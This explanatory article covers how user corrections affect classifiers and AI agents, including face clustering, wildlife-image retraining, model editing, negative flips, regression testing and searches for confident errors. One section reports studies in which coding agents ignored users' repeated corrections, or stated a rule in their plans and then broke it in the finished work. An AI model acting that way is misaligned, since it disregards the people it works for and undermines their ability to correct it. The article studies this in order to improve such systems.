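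Immich's *Better Facial Recognition Clusters* recommends a way to get cleaner groups of faces in large libraries. The user first raises the number of similar faces needed to create a person, to 20 in a library of about 100,000 pictures, then resets the groups and runs the recognition again. Afterwards the user lowers the number to 10 and then to 3, and each time the software processes only the faces that still have no person. People who appear in many pictures therefore get solid groups before people who appear in fewer are added.

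The reset deletes every name that users have assigned. The guide warns about this and suggests testing settings before naming anyone. But a family usually discovers that the library mixes up their daughters only after naming them and starting to correct the mistakes. The recommended reset then improves the groups but discards those corrections, so the family has to name everyone again.

The evidence for digiKam, a desktop photo manager, comes from one conversation on a user forum, *Rebuilding the Face Recognition Model in Digikam 8.5.0*. A user who had marked and named faces in more than 10,000 pictures wanted the program to keep those names and relearn everything else from them overnight. The request was reasonable, because the names were the only part of the system that people had checked. Another user advised deleting the file that holds the face recognition data. The first user reported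 that this also removed all the faces the program already knew, and that they would have to go through 100,000 pictures again. Nobody in the conversation confirmed the cause, so other digiKam users may have a different experience.

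## How corrections change a trained classifier, and whether they last

Suppose the library used a trained classifier instead of groups of faces. The classifier labels Bea's dim picture "Ana", and the girls' mother changes the name. How the classifier labels the next dim picture depends on what the software does with her correction.

### Four ways to use a correction

The software can simply overwrite the output for that one picture, which leaves the classifier as it was.

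A developer can instead add the picture to the training set with its new label and retrain the classifier. All users share one network, so retraining can change the answer for any picture, for better or worse. It doesn't guarantee the right answer for the corrected picture, because that picture is only one example among thousands.

Another option is to store the correction as an exception that the software looks up before it accepts the classifier's answer. If the lookup requires an exact match, the exception applies only to copies of the same picture. Allowing near matches extends it to similar pictures, including ones the family hasn't taken yet.

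Finally, the developer can edit the model directly by adjusting some of its weights, the numbers it learned in training, until it gets this picture right. This is much quicker than retraining on the whole library, but the same weights also affect other answers, so the edit can change those too.

| Use of the correction | The same picture | Another dim picture of Bea | A picture of her grandfather |
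|---|---|---|---|
| Overwrite the output | Right | No change | No change |
| Retrain | Usually right | Often improves | May change either way |
| Store an exception | Right | Right if the exception reaches that far | No change, unless the exception reaches too far |
| Edit the weights | Right at first, though later edits can undo it | May improve | May change, with more risk after many edits |

A developer can combine these, for example by overwriting the output at once and retraining every few months.

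### Retraining on the Gorongosa camera traps

*Iterative Human and Automated Identification of Wildlife Images* (Miao, Liu and colleagues, 2021) tested retraining on a large scale, using 630,544 images from 60 motion-triggered cameras in Gorongosa National Park, Mozambique. The images fell into 55 categories, mostly species but also empty shots and fires. The researchers estimate that one trained expert needs about 200 working days to label a million such images. The categories are very uneven in size, with baboons, warthogs and waterbuck making up more than 60% of the animal images and pangolins appearing in only 22.

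To imitate two seasons of work, the researchers divided the images of the 41 most common categories into two sets. The first set had 26 categories, and the second had the same 26 plus 15 new ones. They used the other 14 categories to teach the model to flag unfamiliar animals and to test whether it did.

They trained a model on the first set and ran it on the training images of the second. Based on the energy score, the software accepted 78.7% of the predictions as pseudo-labels and used people's labels for the other 21.3%. The model then trained on both kinds of label in three rounds. After each round, the best model so far relabelled the images that no person had labelled. The researchers also added a technique for rare species, which reuses features the model has learned from common ones, such as the body shape most antelopes share.

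Of the accepted predictions, 92.4% were right. The errors included about a quarter of the images from the 15 new categories, which the first model could only assign to the categories it had been trained on.

| Version | Labels from people | Average class accuracy | Accuracy on the 15 new categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retraining | 100% | 75.8% | 63.9% |
| Full method | 21.3% | 77.2% | 68.1% |
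| Reduced version | Described inconsistently | 69.2% | 61.2% |

The study's text describes the reduced version as the method without human annotation, but its results table lists it as the method without pseudo-label training and the rare-species technique. The table must be more accurate, because a model with no human labels for the 15 new categories could not have classified 61.2% of their images correctly. The eight-point gap therefore measures the combined effect of the pseudo-labels and the rare-species technique, not the effect of the human annotation.

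Average class accuracy gives every category the same weight, whether it has 41 training images or 20,500, so it can hide losses on common species. Accuracy on waterbuck was 82.4% with the full method and 88.8% when people labelled everything, and accuracy on bushbuck was 72.3% compared with 84.5%. The full method did better on most rare species, including servals, where its accuracy was 60% compared with 45% for full annotation. When categories are weighted by their number of training images, overall accuracy is about 82% for the full method and 88% for full annotation. The full method is therefore better for finding rare animals but worse for counting common ones. Some of its advantage on rare species probably comes from the technique designed for them, which the fully annotated model did not use.

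Miao and colleagues then ran their model on 623,333 new, unlabelled images from the same sites. The software again accepted 78.7% of the predictions, or about 490,000. Two experts checked 1,000 of these at random and agreed with 88.6%. At that rate, roughly 56,000 of the accepted labels are wrong, though given sampling error the number could be between about 46,000 and 66,000.

The new images included two species the model had never trained on: leopards, which had returned to the park on their own, and African wild dogs, which conservationists had reintroduced. The software flagged 20 of the 24 wild dog images and four of the five leopard images. It put the other five in the wrong categories without flagging them.

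The researchers consider 88% accuracy sufficient to relieve the backlog of unlabelled images. But they also propose to train the next version on accepted predictions, about one in nine of which would be wrong. Training on such errors is how confirmation bias starts, so they recommend repeating the random check. The study measured only one update, so it's unclear whether a fifth would still help. It also didn't compare the flagged images with an equal number chosen at random, so it can't show how much the choice of images mattered.

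The 2026 classifier of software users' comments runs a similar cycle of correction and retraining. *Can Active Label Correction Improve LLM-based Modular AI Systems?* (Taneja and Goel, 2024) compares such a cycle with random checking. The test started from about 5,000 airline queries that GPT-3.5, now an old language model, had sorted by topic, labelling 29.8% of them wrongly. In each round, the software trained a small classifier on all the labels and sent out for correction the 2.5% of queries whose labels the classifier gave the lowest probability. It also replaced labels when the classifier predicted a different one with very high confidence, and left out some other doubtful ones.

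After nine rounds, simulated reviewers had corrected or confirmed 22.5% of the queries, and the classifier was within one percentage point of one trained on correct labels. Checking queries at random improved it more slowly. Before each new round, the software discarded its own changes and kept only the reviewers' corrections, so its mistakes did not become permanent. The simulated reviewers always knew the right answer, and real ones would do worse.

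Taneja and Goel also measured how much patterned labeling errors reduce a classifier's accuracy. A classifier trained on GPT-3.5's labels was 84.0% accurate. One trained with the same number of wrong labels scattered at random was 97.2% accurate, only slightly below the 98.2% achieved with correct labels.

### Forgetting and negative flips

Training a model further on corrections can make it worse at what it already does well, which researchers call forgetting. *Aging with GRACE* (Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022) measured forgetting in a classifier that sorts United States Supreme Court documents into 11 topics. The classifier was right on 99% of 914 older documents but only 55% of 931 later ones, partly because the rules for assigning topics had changed. The researchers gave it the later documents one at a time and, after each mistake, trained it a little more on that document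 alone.

After 415 such corrections, accuracy on the older documents had dropped from 99% to 52%. The classifier was also right on only 52% of the corrected documents, so later corrections had undone many of the earlier ones. The changed rules probably explain part of the drop, because a later document could resemble an older one and still belong to a different topic. When the researchers periodically retrained the classifier on all the corrections so far, it was right on 83% of the corrected documents and 67% of the older ones.

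None of the versions in this experiment trained on the old documents again, because a developer may no longer have them. A family that still has its labelled pictures can include them every time it retrains the network, which helps the network keep recognising Grandfather while it learns to recognise Bea.

Even retraining on everything produces some new errors. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, open with the case of a photo collection whose improved software makes mistakes that the old software didn't. They call a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong a negative flip. For $N$ test pictures, with $y_i$ the right answer for picture $i$, the negative flip rate is

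$$\text{NFR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left(\hat{y}_i^{\text{new}} \neq y_i,\ \hat{y}_i^{\text{old}} = y_i\right)$$

which is just the share of pictures that flip in this way. The researchers compared two image classifiers with the same design and the same training pictures. Only the random starting values of their weights differed. Both were right 78.3% of the time, but they differed on 10.4% of the test pictures. Replacing one with the other would therefore fix about 5.2% of the pictures and break another 5.2%. In a library of 50,000 pictures, that is 2,600 new mistakes from an update that leaves the accuracy exactly where it was.

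Even when Yan and colleagues replaced AlexNet, an early image classifier, with a much more accurate one, 3% of the pictures went from correctly to incorrectly labeled. Adding a class can also cause new errors. According to *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025), a small shift in the boundaries between classes can turn even a confident, correct prediction into a wrong one. If the family adds a new cousin to the library, the classifier may start labeling some pictures of Bea as the cousin.

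A review threshold won't catch all negative flips. *ELODI* (2022) notes that they typically include high-confidence mistakes as well as borderline cases. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) looked for signals that would predict which correct answers a language model loses in an update, and found none that works universally.

Developers can train a new model to produce fewer flips. Yan and colleagues added a penalty for differing from the old model, with extra weight on pictures that the old model had got right. In one test, this lowered the negative flip rate from 6.4% to 2.4%, while the new model's overall error rate stayed close to 30%. The method needs correct labels, which the family's corrections can also supply, because otherwise the new model would learn to copy the old one's mistakes too.

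### Exceptions stored outside the model

Stored exceptions avoid forgetting because the model's weights don't change. The Sanskrit reading aid described in *A Word-Level Digital Reader of the Prasthānatrayī with Śaṅkara's Bhāṣya* (Maharaj, 2026) keeps them in a correction file. One entry can apply in thousands of places because some word forms occur that often in the commentary.

This works badly for a form with two meanings, because the dictionary gives each form a single analysis throughout the commentary, and a correction that fits one passage can be wrong in another. Reviewers see one to three real occurrences of a form, which may not include those where the correction is wrong. The file preserves mistaken corrections as reliably as sound ones, although Maharaj argues that the resource "can only get more accurate" as scholars use it. He evaluated the machine's analyses but not the corrections.

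GRACE, a method from Hartvigsen and colleagues, applies a correction to similar inputs as well as the original one. A neural network processes an input in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. When the model makes an error, GRACE stores the list that enters a chosen layer, gives it a radius, and learns a replacement for the layer's output that leads to the right answer. If a later input produces a list at that layer within the radius of the nearest stored list, GRACE uses the stored replacement. Otherwise the layer works as before.

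If a new correction falls close to an existing one with the same label, GRACE widens the existing correction's radius to include the new case. If the labels differ, it stores both corrections and sets each radius to half the distance between them.

On the toy line from the earlier examples, suppose the classifier labels every face below 0.60 as Ana. The mother corrects Bea's picture at 0.55, and the software stores the correction as an exception with a radius of 0.10. Later she corrects a dim picture of Ana at 0.48, which the software had labeled as Bea because of that exception. The two corrections are 0.07 apart, so each now has a radius of half that distance, 0.035.

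| New face | Position | No exceptions | After the first correction | After the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bea in poor light | 0.57 | Ana | Bea | Bea |
| Bea in very poor light | 0.50 | Ana | Bea | Ana |
| Ana in poor light | 0.48 | Ana | Bea | Ana |
| Ana in profile | −0.58 | Ana | Ana | Ana |

With GRACE, the picture of Ana in profile keeps its name throughout, because GRACE draws a small circle around the corrected face. PhotoPrism's rule excluded the picture because it shrinks the radius of Ana's whole group. But with GRACE, a correction for Ana also causes one of Bea's pictures to be labeled as Ana again, because no radius can separate the sisters where their face embeddings overlap.

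On the Supreme Court documents, GRACE kept 82% of its corrections and classified 81% of the older documents correctly, far better than continued training. Its accuracy on the older documents still fell by 18 points. Since the original weights hadn't changed, those errors must come from exceptions being applied to documents they shouldn't have covered.

Editing the weights directly worked much worse over a long series of corrections. After edits by one such method, MEND, the same classifier was right on 19% of the older documents and 27% of the corrected ones. Another method, ROME, was used to edit a language model that wrote false statements in biographies. The results were measured by perplexity, which is lower when a model gives a text a higher probability. After 1,392 edits, ROME had roughly doubled the perplexity on ordinary text, from 16 to 30, and had lowered it on the corrected sentences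 only from 133 to 104. GRACE kept perplexity at 16 on ordinary text and lowered it to 7 on the corrected sentences, though it needed almost one stored entry per sentence. Earlier work had mostly tested editors on single edits, where little damage can accumulate.

GRACE edits can also help with inputs the model hasn't seen. In a test with 3,000 edits to a question-answering model, answers to unseen rewordings of the corrected questions improved steadily. Larger radii helped more but also disturbed more unrelated answers. However, correcting one answer doesn't correct others that depend on it. In an example from Hartvigsen and colleagues, changing a model's answer about the latest pandemic in the United States from swine flu to COVID doesn't change its answer about the second-latest.

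A developer can inspect or delete a GRACE entry without changing the model. But the stored lists work with only one network, so moving the corrections to a new one requires the original inputs and the right answers.

### Whether corrected language models repeat their mistakes

For a language model, an exception can be text that the software adds to the prompt. The feedback memory of Tandon and colleagues was an early version. Several recent studies test the idea on agents, which are language models that work through a task in steps, using tools such as a code editor. An agent keeps nothing from one session to the next except what the software saves.

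Guo, Patir and colleagues (2026), in *PRECEPT*, had three coding agents write programs that worked but contained a security flaw. When shown the failing security test, the agents fixed the flaw in 85.7% of cases. In later sessions, they wrote the same kind of flaw 26.7% of the time, almost as often as agents that had never seen the earlier failure (27.5%).

The results depended on how similar the later task was. The figures here are for tasks that came straight after the fix:

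| Situation | Flaw in a variant of the fixed task | Flaw of the same kind in a different task |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier fix | 36.7% | 18.3% |
| New session after the fix | 35.6% | 21.7% |
| Same session as the fix | 13.9% | 20.0% |
| New session with the agent's own note | 13.9% | 13.9% |

The differences in the last column are too small to be reliable. A fix kept in the conversation or in a note clearly helped only with near copies of the same task. The agents never wrote a note unless the researchers asked for one, and nearly half of the notes named functions or fields from the task the agents had just fixed. Giving the agents general advice, in the form of all 218 principles from a published guide to secure programming, lowered the rate only from 27.5% to 24.2%. Rewriting the relevant principle for the type of code at hand lowered it to 16.7%.

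PRECEPT, the researchers' own system, rewrites the principles after each failure and lowered the rate to 11.5%. The corrections in this study came from automated tests, all three agents ran on the same language model, and the study used only 14 sequences of tasks. The researchers also picked tasks that the agents often failed, so the rates are higher than they would be in ordinary work.

Corrections are more likely to last when the agent meets exactly the same task again. In *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026), agents repaired their own mistakes and saved the lessons. Of the mistakes they had repaired once, 76.9% stayed repaired at a second encounter and 67.3% at a third. Without the saved lessons, the figures were 52.4% and 42.9%, which means many apparent repairs were lucky.

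Corrections from real users were the starting point for Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *TellOnce*. They went through 32 long transcripts of people working with coding agents and collected 142 cases in which an agent had acted against a user's correction. From these they built 19 tasks with 29 requirements, such as cleaning up temporary files, and tried six models:

| What the agent received | Requirements met |
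|---|---|
| No record of past corrections | 31.6% |
| Corrections retrieved by a memory program, Mem0 | 42.5% |
| All the rules, written out in the prompt | 55.0% |
| Only the relevant rules | 54.0% |
| Relevant rules, plus a check of the agent's work | 70.1% |

Agents sometimes repeated a rule in their plans and then broke it in the finished work. Showing the model the correction was therefore not enough, and a separate check that could send the work back helped more than choosing the right rules. These requirements come from cases where agents had already gone wrong, so the table exaggerates how often agents ignore corrections in general. Still, other studies found the same behaviour. When the coding agents in *Wink* (2026) failed to recover from a mistake, the most common reason, in 37% of cases, was that they ignored instructions from software to change course. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection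 of real coding sessions, includes one in which an agent kept changing the wrong animation setting despite the user's repeated corrections.

Keeping a record of a failure in a language model's prompt can even make the model more likely to repeat it. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) tested small language models that had just seen one of their own commands fail. On 19% of items, the model then repeated the failed command word for word, although it would not have written that command before the attempt. Language models tend to continue patterns in the text they receive, and the failed command was now part of that text. The paper recommends keeping the explanation of the failure in the prompt but leaving out the command.

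A wrong note can also keep causing errors after it is deleted. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes how a faulty lesson leads an agent to act wrongly, after which the software draws a new lesson from the record of those actions. Deleting the first lesson leaves the second in place, much as deleting "Internet cookies" from NELL's baked goods left "files" behind. The researchers' remedy is to store only records of what happened, write new guidance for each task and discard it afterwards. On a set of simulated science tasks, one model succeeded 30.6% of the time with this method and 7.2% when it kept both records and lessons. A stronger model did about equally well either way, succeeding 54.1% of the time with this method and 56.3% when it kept both. The researchers claim only that their evidence is consistent with errors reproducing themselves.

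Where a person makes the correction also matters. In *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026), agents saved users' false claims in their notes. Telling the agent to edit the notes worked better than taking the claim back in conversation. With one agent program, two requests to edit the notes reduced later failures from 35.3% to 29.9%, even though three-quarters of the saved claims remained in the notes.

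The study with the best results also has the weakest design. *Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* (2026) reports that after developers added a rule for each of nine kinds of error, none of those errors recurred in a combined 74 later sessions. It describes one deployment without a comparison group, and it counts sessions rather than opportunities for the errors to occur. Even if an error could have recurred in every session, 74 sessions without one would be compatible with a true recurrence rate of about 4% per session.

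### Regression tests

Developers can use a regression test to check whether corrections have lasted before they release a new version. They keep the inputs that people have corrected, together with the right answers, and run every new version on them. If the family has corrected 200 pictures and a new version gets 195 right, the developer can look at the other five before deciding whether to release that version.

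How the developer runs the test affects what a pass means. With stored exceptions switched on, the software looks up the answers, so the test doesn't measure the new classifier and needs a second run with them switched off. If the corrected pictures are also in the training set, the network may have memorised them. Holding some back avoids that but leaves fewer to train on. An agent's output varies from run to run, so one pass may be luck. PRECEPT keeps a revised principle only if repeated new runs produce more secure code and nearly as much working code.

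Even a well-run test covers only the cases in it, so a new version that gets all of Bea's corrected pictures right may still misfile her next one. Guo and colleagues' agents also made mistakes when the task changed.

A set made up only of corrected pictures also can't reveal negative flips from the original classifier, because that classifier got all of them wrong. To detect these flips, the developer has to add pictures that the original classifier got right. Yan and colleagues compared two equally accurate classifiers, and an update from one to the other would cause errors on about 66 of every 1,000 such pictures.

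Testing one component alone can also mislead. *RAGFlip* (2026) examined systems that search for passages and then answer questions from them. Across three replacement search models, there were 424 cases in which the new search lost relevant passages that the old one had found. The system had already answered wrongly in 345 of those cases. Of the 79 answers that had been right, 76 became wrong. A test of the search alone would count all 424 cases as regressions, but users would notice only the 76 answers that became wrong, so developers should test the finished answers too.

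The corrected pictures also cover only the mistakes that somebody noticed. If the library files a picture of Bea under Ana with a score of 0.97 and nobody checks it, that picture never becomes a test case, and a new version can repeat the error and still pass the test.

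## Errors the system makes with high confidence

When people review predictions by confidence score, nobody sees or corrects a wrong name that scores above the review threshold, however good the reviewers are. The system can then keep making the same mistake for as long as the family uses the library. Researchers call such high-confidence errors "unknown unknowns" and wrong predictions with low scores "known unknowns".

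Bea's misfiled pictures become harder to catch as they pile up. The dim picture that started the trouble scored 0.55, low enough to trigger a question. On the toy line, once six of her faces are in Ana's group, a new picture of her at 0.90 is only 0.02 from the nearest one. A score based on that distance might be 0.97, far above a threshold of 0.80, so the new picture would be misfiled without a question.

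### Where the confidence comes from

A system can make high-confidence errors when a whole group is missing from its training data. Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, give the example of a classifier trained on pictures of black dogs and of white and brown cats. Colour separates those pictures perfectly, so the classifier can ignore noses and whiskers. It then labels a white dog "cat" with high confidence.

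A group can also be present in the data but too rare for the system to learn well. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) tested a method for finding groups of related errors made by a classifier that sorted celebrity portraits by sex. One group of errors consisted of men with blonde hair and no big nose, a combination found in about 1.5% of the men and 22% of the women. The classifier recognised the hair and the nose correctly but still gave the wrong sex.

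Sometimes the inputs change after training. If a developer trains a classifier on reviews of electronics and then uses it on reviews of books, the classifier may treat "predictable" as praise, which it would be for a battery, when the reviewer is complaining about a novel.

Wrong labels in the training data have a similar effect. If someone labelled Bea's dim pictures "Ana" before training, a classifier that fits those labels perfectly will also label the next one "Ana", with a high score. *amc* (2025), which describes a language-model tool for compiling telescope bibliographies, reports errors in the project's human-labelled dataset and notes that people often wrongly assume that human performance is perfect. Reviewers can also add wrong labels later, for example when an uncle confirms that a picture of Bea shows Ana.

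### Confident errors in a calibrated system

A system can make high-confidence errors even when its scores are accurate. If it is calibrated, about one in a hundred predictions scored at 0.99 will be wrong, or about 400 pictures if the library accepts 40,000 at that score.

Maurer and Bennette (2018), in *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence*, criticise earlier research for ignoring this. Several studies counted any error scored above 0.65 as an unknown unknown, although about 35% of predictions at that score should be wrong. Maurer and Bennette compare the number of errors found with the number that the scores imply. If people check $B$ predictions with confidence scores $c_1, \dots, c_B$, the ratio is

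$$\frac{\text{errors found}}{\sum_{i=1}^{B}(1 - c_i)}$$

Among 100 pictures scored at 0.97 confidence, the family should expect three errors. If they find twelve, the ratio of actual to expected errors is 4 instead of 1, so the scores are too high and the developer should recalibrate them.

A system can have a ratio of 1 and still repeat an error. Suppose the library scores 1,000 pictures at 0.99 and gets ten wrong, as many as that score predicts. If the ten have nothing in common, they are probably slips. But they could be the only ten dim pictures of Bea in the set. The library would then be calibrated overall even though it got every dim picture of her wrong.

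### Paying people to beat the machine

In 2011, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, in *Beat the Machine*, described a game in which people earned money by finding a classifier's confident errors. The classifier was meant to keep advertisements off web pages with hate speech. Such pages make up less than 0.1% of the web, so a random check hardly ever finds one that the classifier has missed. If one page in 1,000 contains hate speech and the classifier gets 95% of each kind of page right, it misses

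$$0.001 \times 0.05 = 0.00005$$

of all pages, or one in 20,000. Somebody who checks 20,000 random pages to find that one will also come across about 1,000 harmless pages that the classifier has wrongly flagged.

Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, submitted addresses of web pages they thought the classifier would get wrong. They earned one cent for every five addresses and up to 50 cents for each error that trusted judges confirmed. In the first version, workers waited minutes or hours to learn whether they had succeeded. The researchers then showed them the classifier's answer immediately, but many workers submitted harmless pages that it had flagged, because those were easier to find. Others submitted random pages and insisted that the classifier was wrong.

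The researchers therefore split the task in two, so that workers looking for missed hate speech could no longer submit the easier kind of error. They also tied the bonus to the classifier's confidence, paying workers the full 50 cents for an error made with full confidence and less for a less confident one.

They compared the game with a common way of checking classifiers, in which people look at equal numbers of pages from each range of confidence scores. They ran the comparison for hate speech and for a second classifier that detected adult content:

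| Classifier | Errors among pages sampled by score | Errors among pages from the game |
|---|---|---|
| Adult content | 16% | More than 25% |
| Hate speech | 9% | 27% |

About a quarter of the errors from the game were pages that the classifier had labelled harmless with 100% confidence. Most errors in the ordinary sample were pages that it had only narrowly misclassified.

The percentages may overstate how efficient the game was. Players saw the classifier's answer before they decided whether to submit a page, and the percentages leave out the pages they tried but didn't submit. The game also can't measure how common an error is, because players search wherever they expect to win.

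The players did find repeated errors, though. Attenberg and colleagues trained a new model to tell apart the missed pages and false alarms that players had found. The model did well on player-found errors it hadn't seen, which would be unlikely if those errors were unrelated. It did poorly on the errors from the ordinary sample, so the two methods had found different faults.

A family could play a version of this game by looking for pictures of Bea under other people's names. Someone who remembers that she wore a yellow raincoat on a dark November afternoon can go straight to that day's pictures.

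### Guided searches for unknown unknowns

Lakkaraju and colleagues use software to choose which predictions people check. The software works with any classifier that gives a label and a confidence score, even if nobody can inspect the classifier's training data. It first groups the accepted predictions by similar features and confidence scores. In Ana's album, the groups might be dim indoor pictures, beach pictures and birthday pictures.

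A person checks one picture from each group. After that, the software chooses the group $i$ with the highest value of

$$\bar{u}_i + b_i$$

and picks a random picture from it. Here $\bar{u}_i$ is the group's average reward so far, where an error earns 1 point minus a charge for the person's time, and $b_i$ is a bonus for groups that people have rarely checked. If three of five dim pictures were wrong and none of five beach pictures were, the search concentrates on the dim ones but occasionally goes back to the beach. The same approach suits a gambler choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts, so researchers call it a multi-armed bandit. Lakkaraju and colleagues also adjusted the averages as a group ran out of unchecked items.

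They tested the search on film reviews, sentences about films, Amazon reviews, and pictures of cats and dogs. The training set for the picture test had only black dogs and cats that weren't black. The search soon made few checks of white cats, which the training data had covered, but it kept returning to brown dogs and checked white chihuahuas until none were left. It came closer to the best possible total reward than checking at random or checking the lowest scores first.

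The search depends on errors occurring in clumps and on the grouping features separating those clumps from correct predictions. If the software groups Ana's album with the same embeddings that fail to distinguish the sisters, it may never isolate Bea. Grouping by brightness or date might work better. The tests also used a large budget of checks, 20% of the accepted predictions, which would be 8,000 in a library with 40,000 accepted pictures.

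Bansal and Weld (2018) report in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns* that a search given the same reward for every error tends to find similar errors repeatedly. On the cat and dog pictures, most of the first five errors the best bandit strategy found were tabby cats near a cage. Bansal and Weld instead give a larger reward for an error that resembles many accepted predictions that no earlier error resembled. By that measure, their search did 24% to 46% better than the bandit on versions of the same four datasets.

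Bansal and Weld reported that their search also beat the simple strategy of checking the least certain accepted predictions first, but when Maurer and Bennette repeated the comparison on 1,000 random samples from each dataset, the simple strategy scored higher by Bansal and Weld's own measure. Maurer and Bennette then designed a search for overconfident predictions. On two datasets it did about as well as the other methods, and on the cat and dog pictures its ratio of found to expected errors was typically 1.2 times that of Bansal and Weld's search and 1.6 times that of the bandit.

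These studies all searched for errors among predictions scored above 0.65. A library with a review threshold of 0.80 would already send some of those predictions to a person, so the results are only weak evidence about finding errors scored at 0.97.

### What followed

Later projects combined human ingenuity with software. *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* describes a task in which workers see a simple rule that approximates how a model makes its confident predictions, and try to contradict the rule. For the library, such a rule might be "a girl with a fringe in a dark room is Ana", and anyone in the family could think of an exception.

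In 2021, Google opened a public challenge to find confident errors among the Open Images pictures for 24 labels. Android Police's *machine learning faces its toughest challenge yet discerning doughnuts from bagels* (2021) explains that the errors could be "rare", such as an obscure dog breed, "tricky", such as a familiar object at a confusing angle, or both.

Finding high-confidence errors can help to fix them. *Illuminating Blind Spots of Language Models with Targeted Agent-in-the-Loop Synthetic Data* (2024) reports that retraining a language model on artificial examples aimed at its blind spots reduced the number of high-confidence errors it made, especially at the highest confidence levels.

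By 2026, much of the research focused on finding groups of related errors, known as error slices. Konforti and colleagues use a classifier that predicts features a person can name, such as a bird's size or a lake in the background, and then predicts the class from those features. Their software finds the features that most affect the wrong predictions, groups the errors by the scores for those features, and lists the features that best explain each group.

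One of their tests used pictures of land birds and water birds, which the classifier tended to confuse when a bird was in front of the wrong background. They looked at the ten most typical pictures in the groups that best matched the known faults. With one version of the classifier, 83% of these pictures belonged to the right fault, compared with 62% for the next-best method. *GH-ESD* (2025) extends this kind of search to individual objects within a picture, and *Towards Automated Error Discovery* (2025) tries to detect and define types of chatbot error absent from its training data.

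Konforti and colleagues' method requires wrong predictions whose right answers are already known, as well as labels for the features. Their software could show that the pictures misfiled under Ana are mostly dim ones of Bea, but only after somebody had found enough of those mistakes.

### Checking a random sample

An audit sample is a random selection of accepted predictions that people check to estimate how many are wrong. It works even if people have no theory about where the errors are and the confidence scores are useless. Two experts checked 1,000 accepted wildlife labels from Gorongosa this way.

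Suppose the family checks 300 accepted pictures and finds no mistakes. If a share $p$ of all accepted pictures is wrong, the chance of finding none in $n$ checks is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If 300 checks find no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is about 1%, so a library of 50,000 accepted pictures could still contain nearly 500 errors. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the same rule to surgeons who haven't yet seen a particular complication, provided they have treated more than 30 patients.

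If the family finds three mistakes in 300 pictures, the best estimate of the error rate is 1%, with a 95% interval from about 0.2% to 2.9%. Unlike a sample with no mistakes, this one also gives the family errors to investigate.

The same equation gives the number of checks needed for a 95% chance of seeing an error at least once:

| How often the error occurs | Checks needed | Time at half a minute each |
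|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | About 300 | 2.5 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 | 25 hours |
| 1 in 20,000 | About 60,000 | 500 hours |

If the family checks only 300 pictures, it has a 26% chance of seeing an error that occurs once in 1,000 pictures. A single case may look like a one-off mistake. Two might make somebody suspect a pattern, but the family would have to check about 4,700 pictures to have a 95% chance of seeing at least two.

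### Sampling by group

A random sample of the whole library contains few pictures of people who rarely appear in the library. If 1% of the accepted pictures are filed under a great-aunt's name, a sample of 300 will include about three of them. Even if all three are right, the 95% upper bound on the error rate for her album is 63%.

The remedy is to draw a separate sample from each group. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, an article on drug safety, notes that the 3/n rule also applies within subgroups, such as patients of one age or sex. The family has to weight the results by the size of each group to get an estimate for the whole library, as in this invented example:

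| Filed under | Accepted pictures | Checked | Wrong | Estimated errors in the album |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great-aunt | 100 | 100 | 5 | 5 |
| Ana | 900 | 100 | 12 | 108 |
| Everyone else | 9,000 | 100 | 1 | 90 |

The estimate is 203 errors in 10,000 pictures, or about 2%. Dividing the 18 errors by the 300 checks would give 6%, which is too high because the sample contains far too many pictures from the two small albums.

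The choice of groups determines which errors a check finds. Bea's missing pictures are in Ana's album, so a check of Bea's album could find every picture correct and miss the problem. In the Norwegian census, a check of the codes the model read as 324 would likewise miss any 324 it had read as 224. If the family doesn't know which album to suspect, it can group the pictures by something other than the predicted name, such as the month or the room.

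### Counting individuals with pairs

Sampling can also show whether a clustering system has found roughly the right number of individuals, which matters to biologists who estimate animal populations from photographs. If the software groups photographs of two whales as one individual, it counts one whale too few, and a person can't correct the error just by typing in the missing whale's name.

Perez, Sheldon and colleagues (2023), in *Human-in-the-Loop Visual Re-ID for Population Size Estimation*, ask people whether two pictures show the same individual. If $d(u)$ is the number of other pictures that show the same individual as picture $u$, the number of individuals in a collection of $n$ pictures is

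$$K = \sum_{u=1}^{n} \frac{1}{1 + d(u)}$$

With four pictures of Ana and three of Bea, each of Ana's contributes 1/4 and each of Bea's contributes 1/3, so the total is 2. To avoid comparing every pair, the method selects some pictures and compares each with some of the others to estimate $d(u)$.

Two pictures chosen at random nearly always show different individuals, so comparing them yields little information. The software therefore selects pictures with few apparent lookalikes more often, because they contribute most to the total, and compares them mostly with similar pictures. It then divides each result by the probability of that selection, which keeps the uneven selection from distorting the count. The similarity scores affect how many answers the software needs, but with enough answers the estimate approaches the true number even if the scores are poor.

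Perez and colleagues tested the method on seven collections of animal pictures, each containing between 24 and 2,056 individuals. Its average error was 12.3%, compared with 80.4% for k-means clustering without human answers and 75.4% for a version of k-means that used the same number of answers to set which pictures must or cannot be grouped together. In 6,280 pictures of 34 macaques, k-means found 80 individuals. The new method estimated 34, give or take 8, from roughly 400 answers.

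Harder collections needed far more human answers. The whale shark pictures took about 47,000, because the software recognised the sharks poorly and most of them appeared in fewer than five pictures. With few answers, the method tended to count too low, and its 95% intervals contained the true number less than 95% of the time. The method assumes that every human answer is right.

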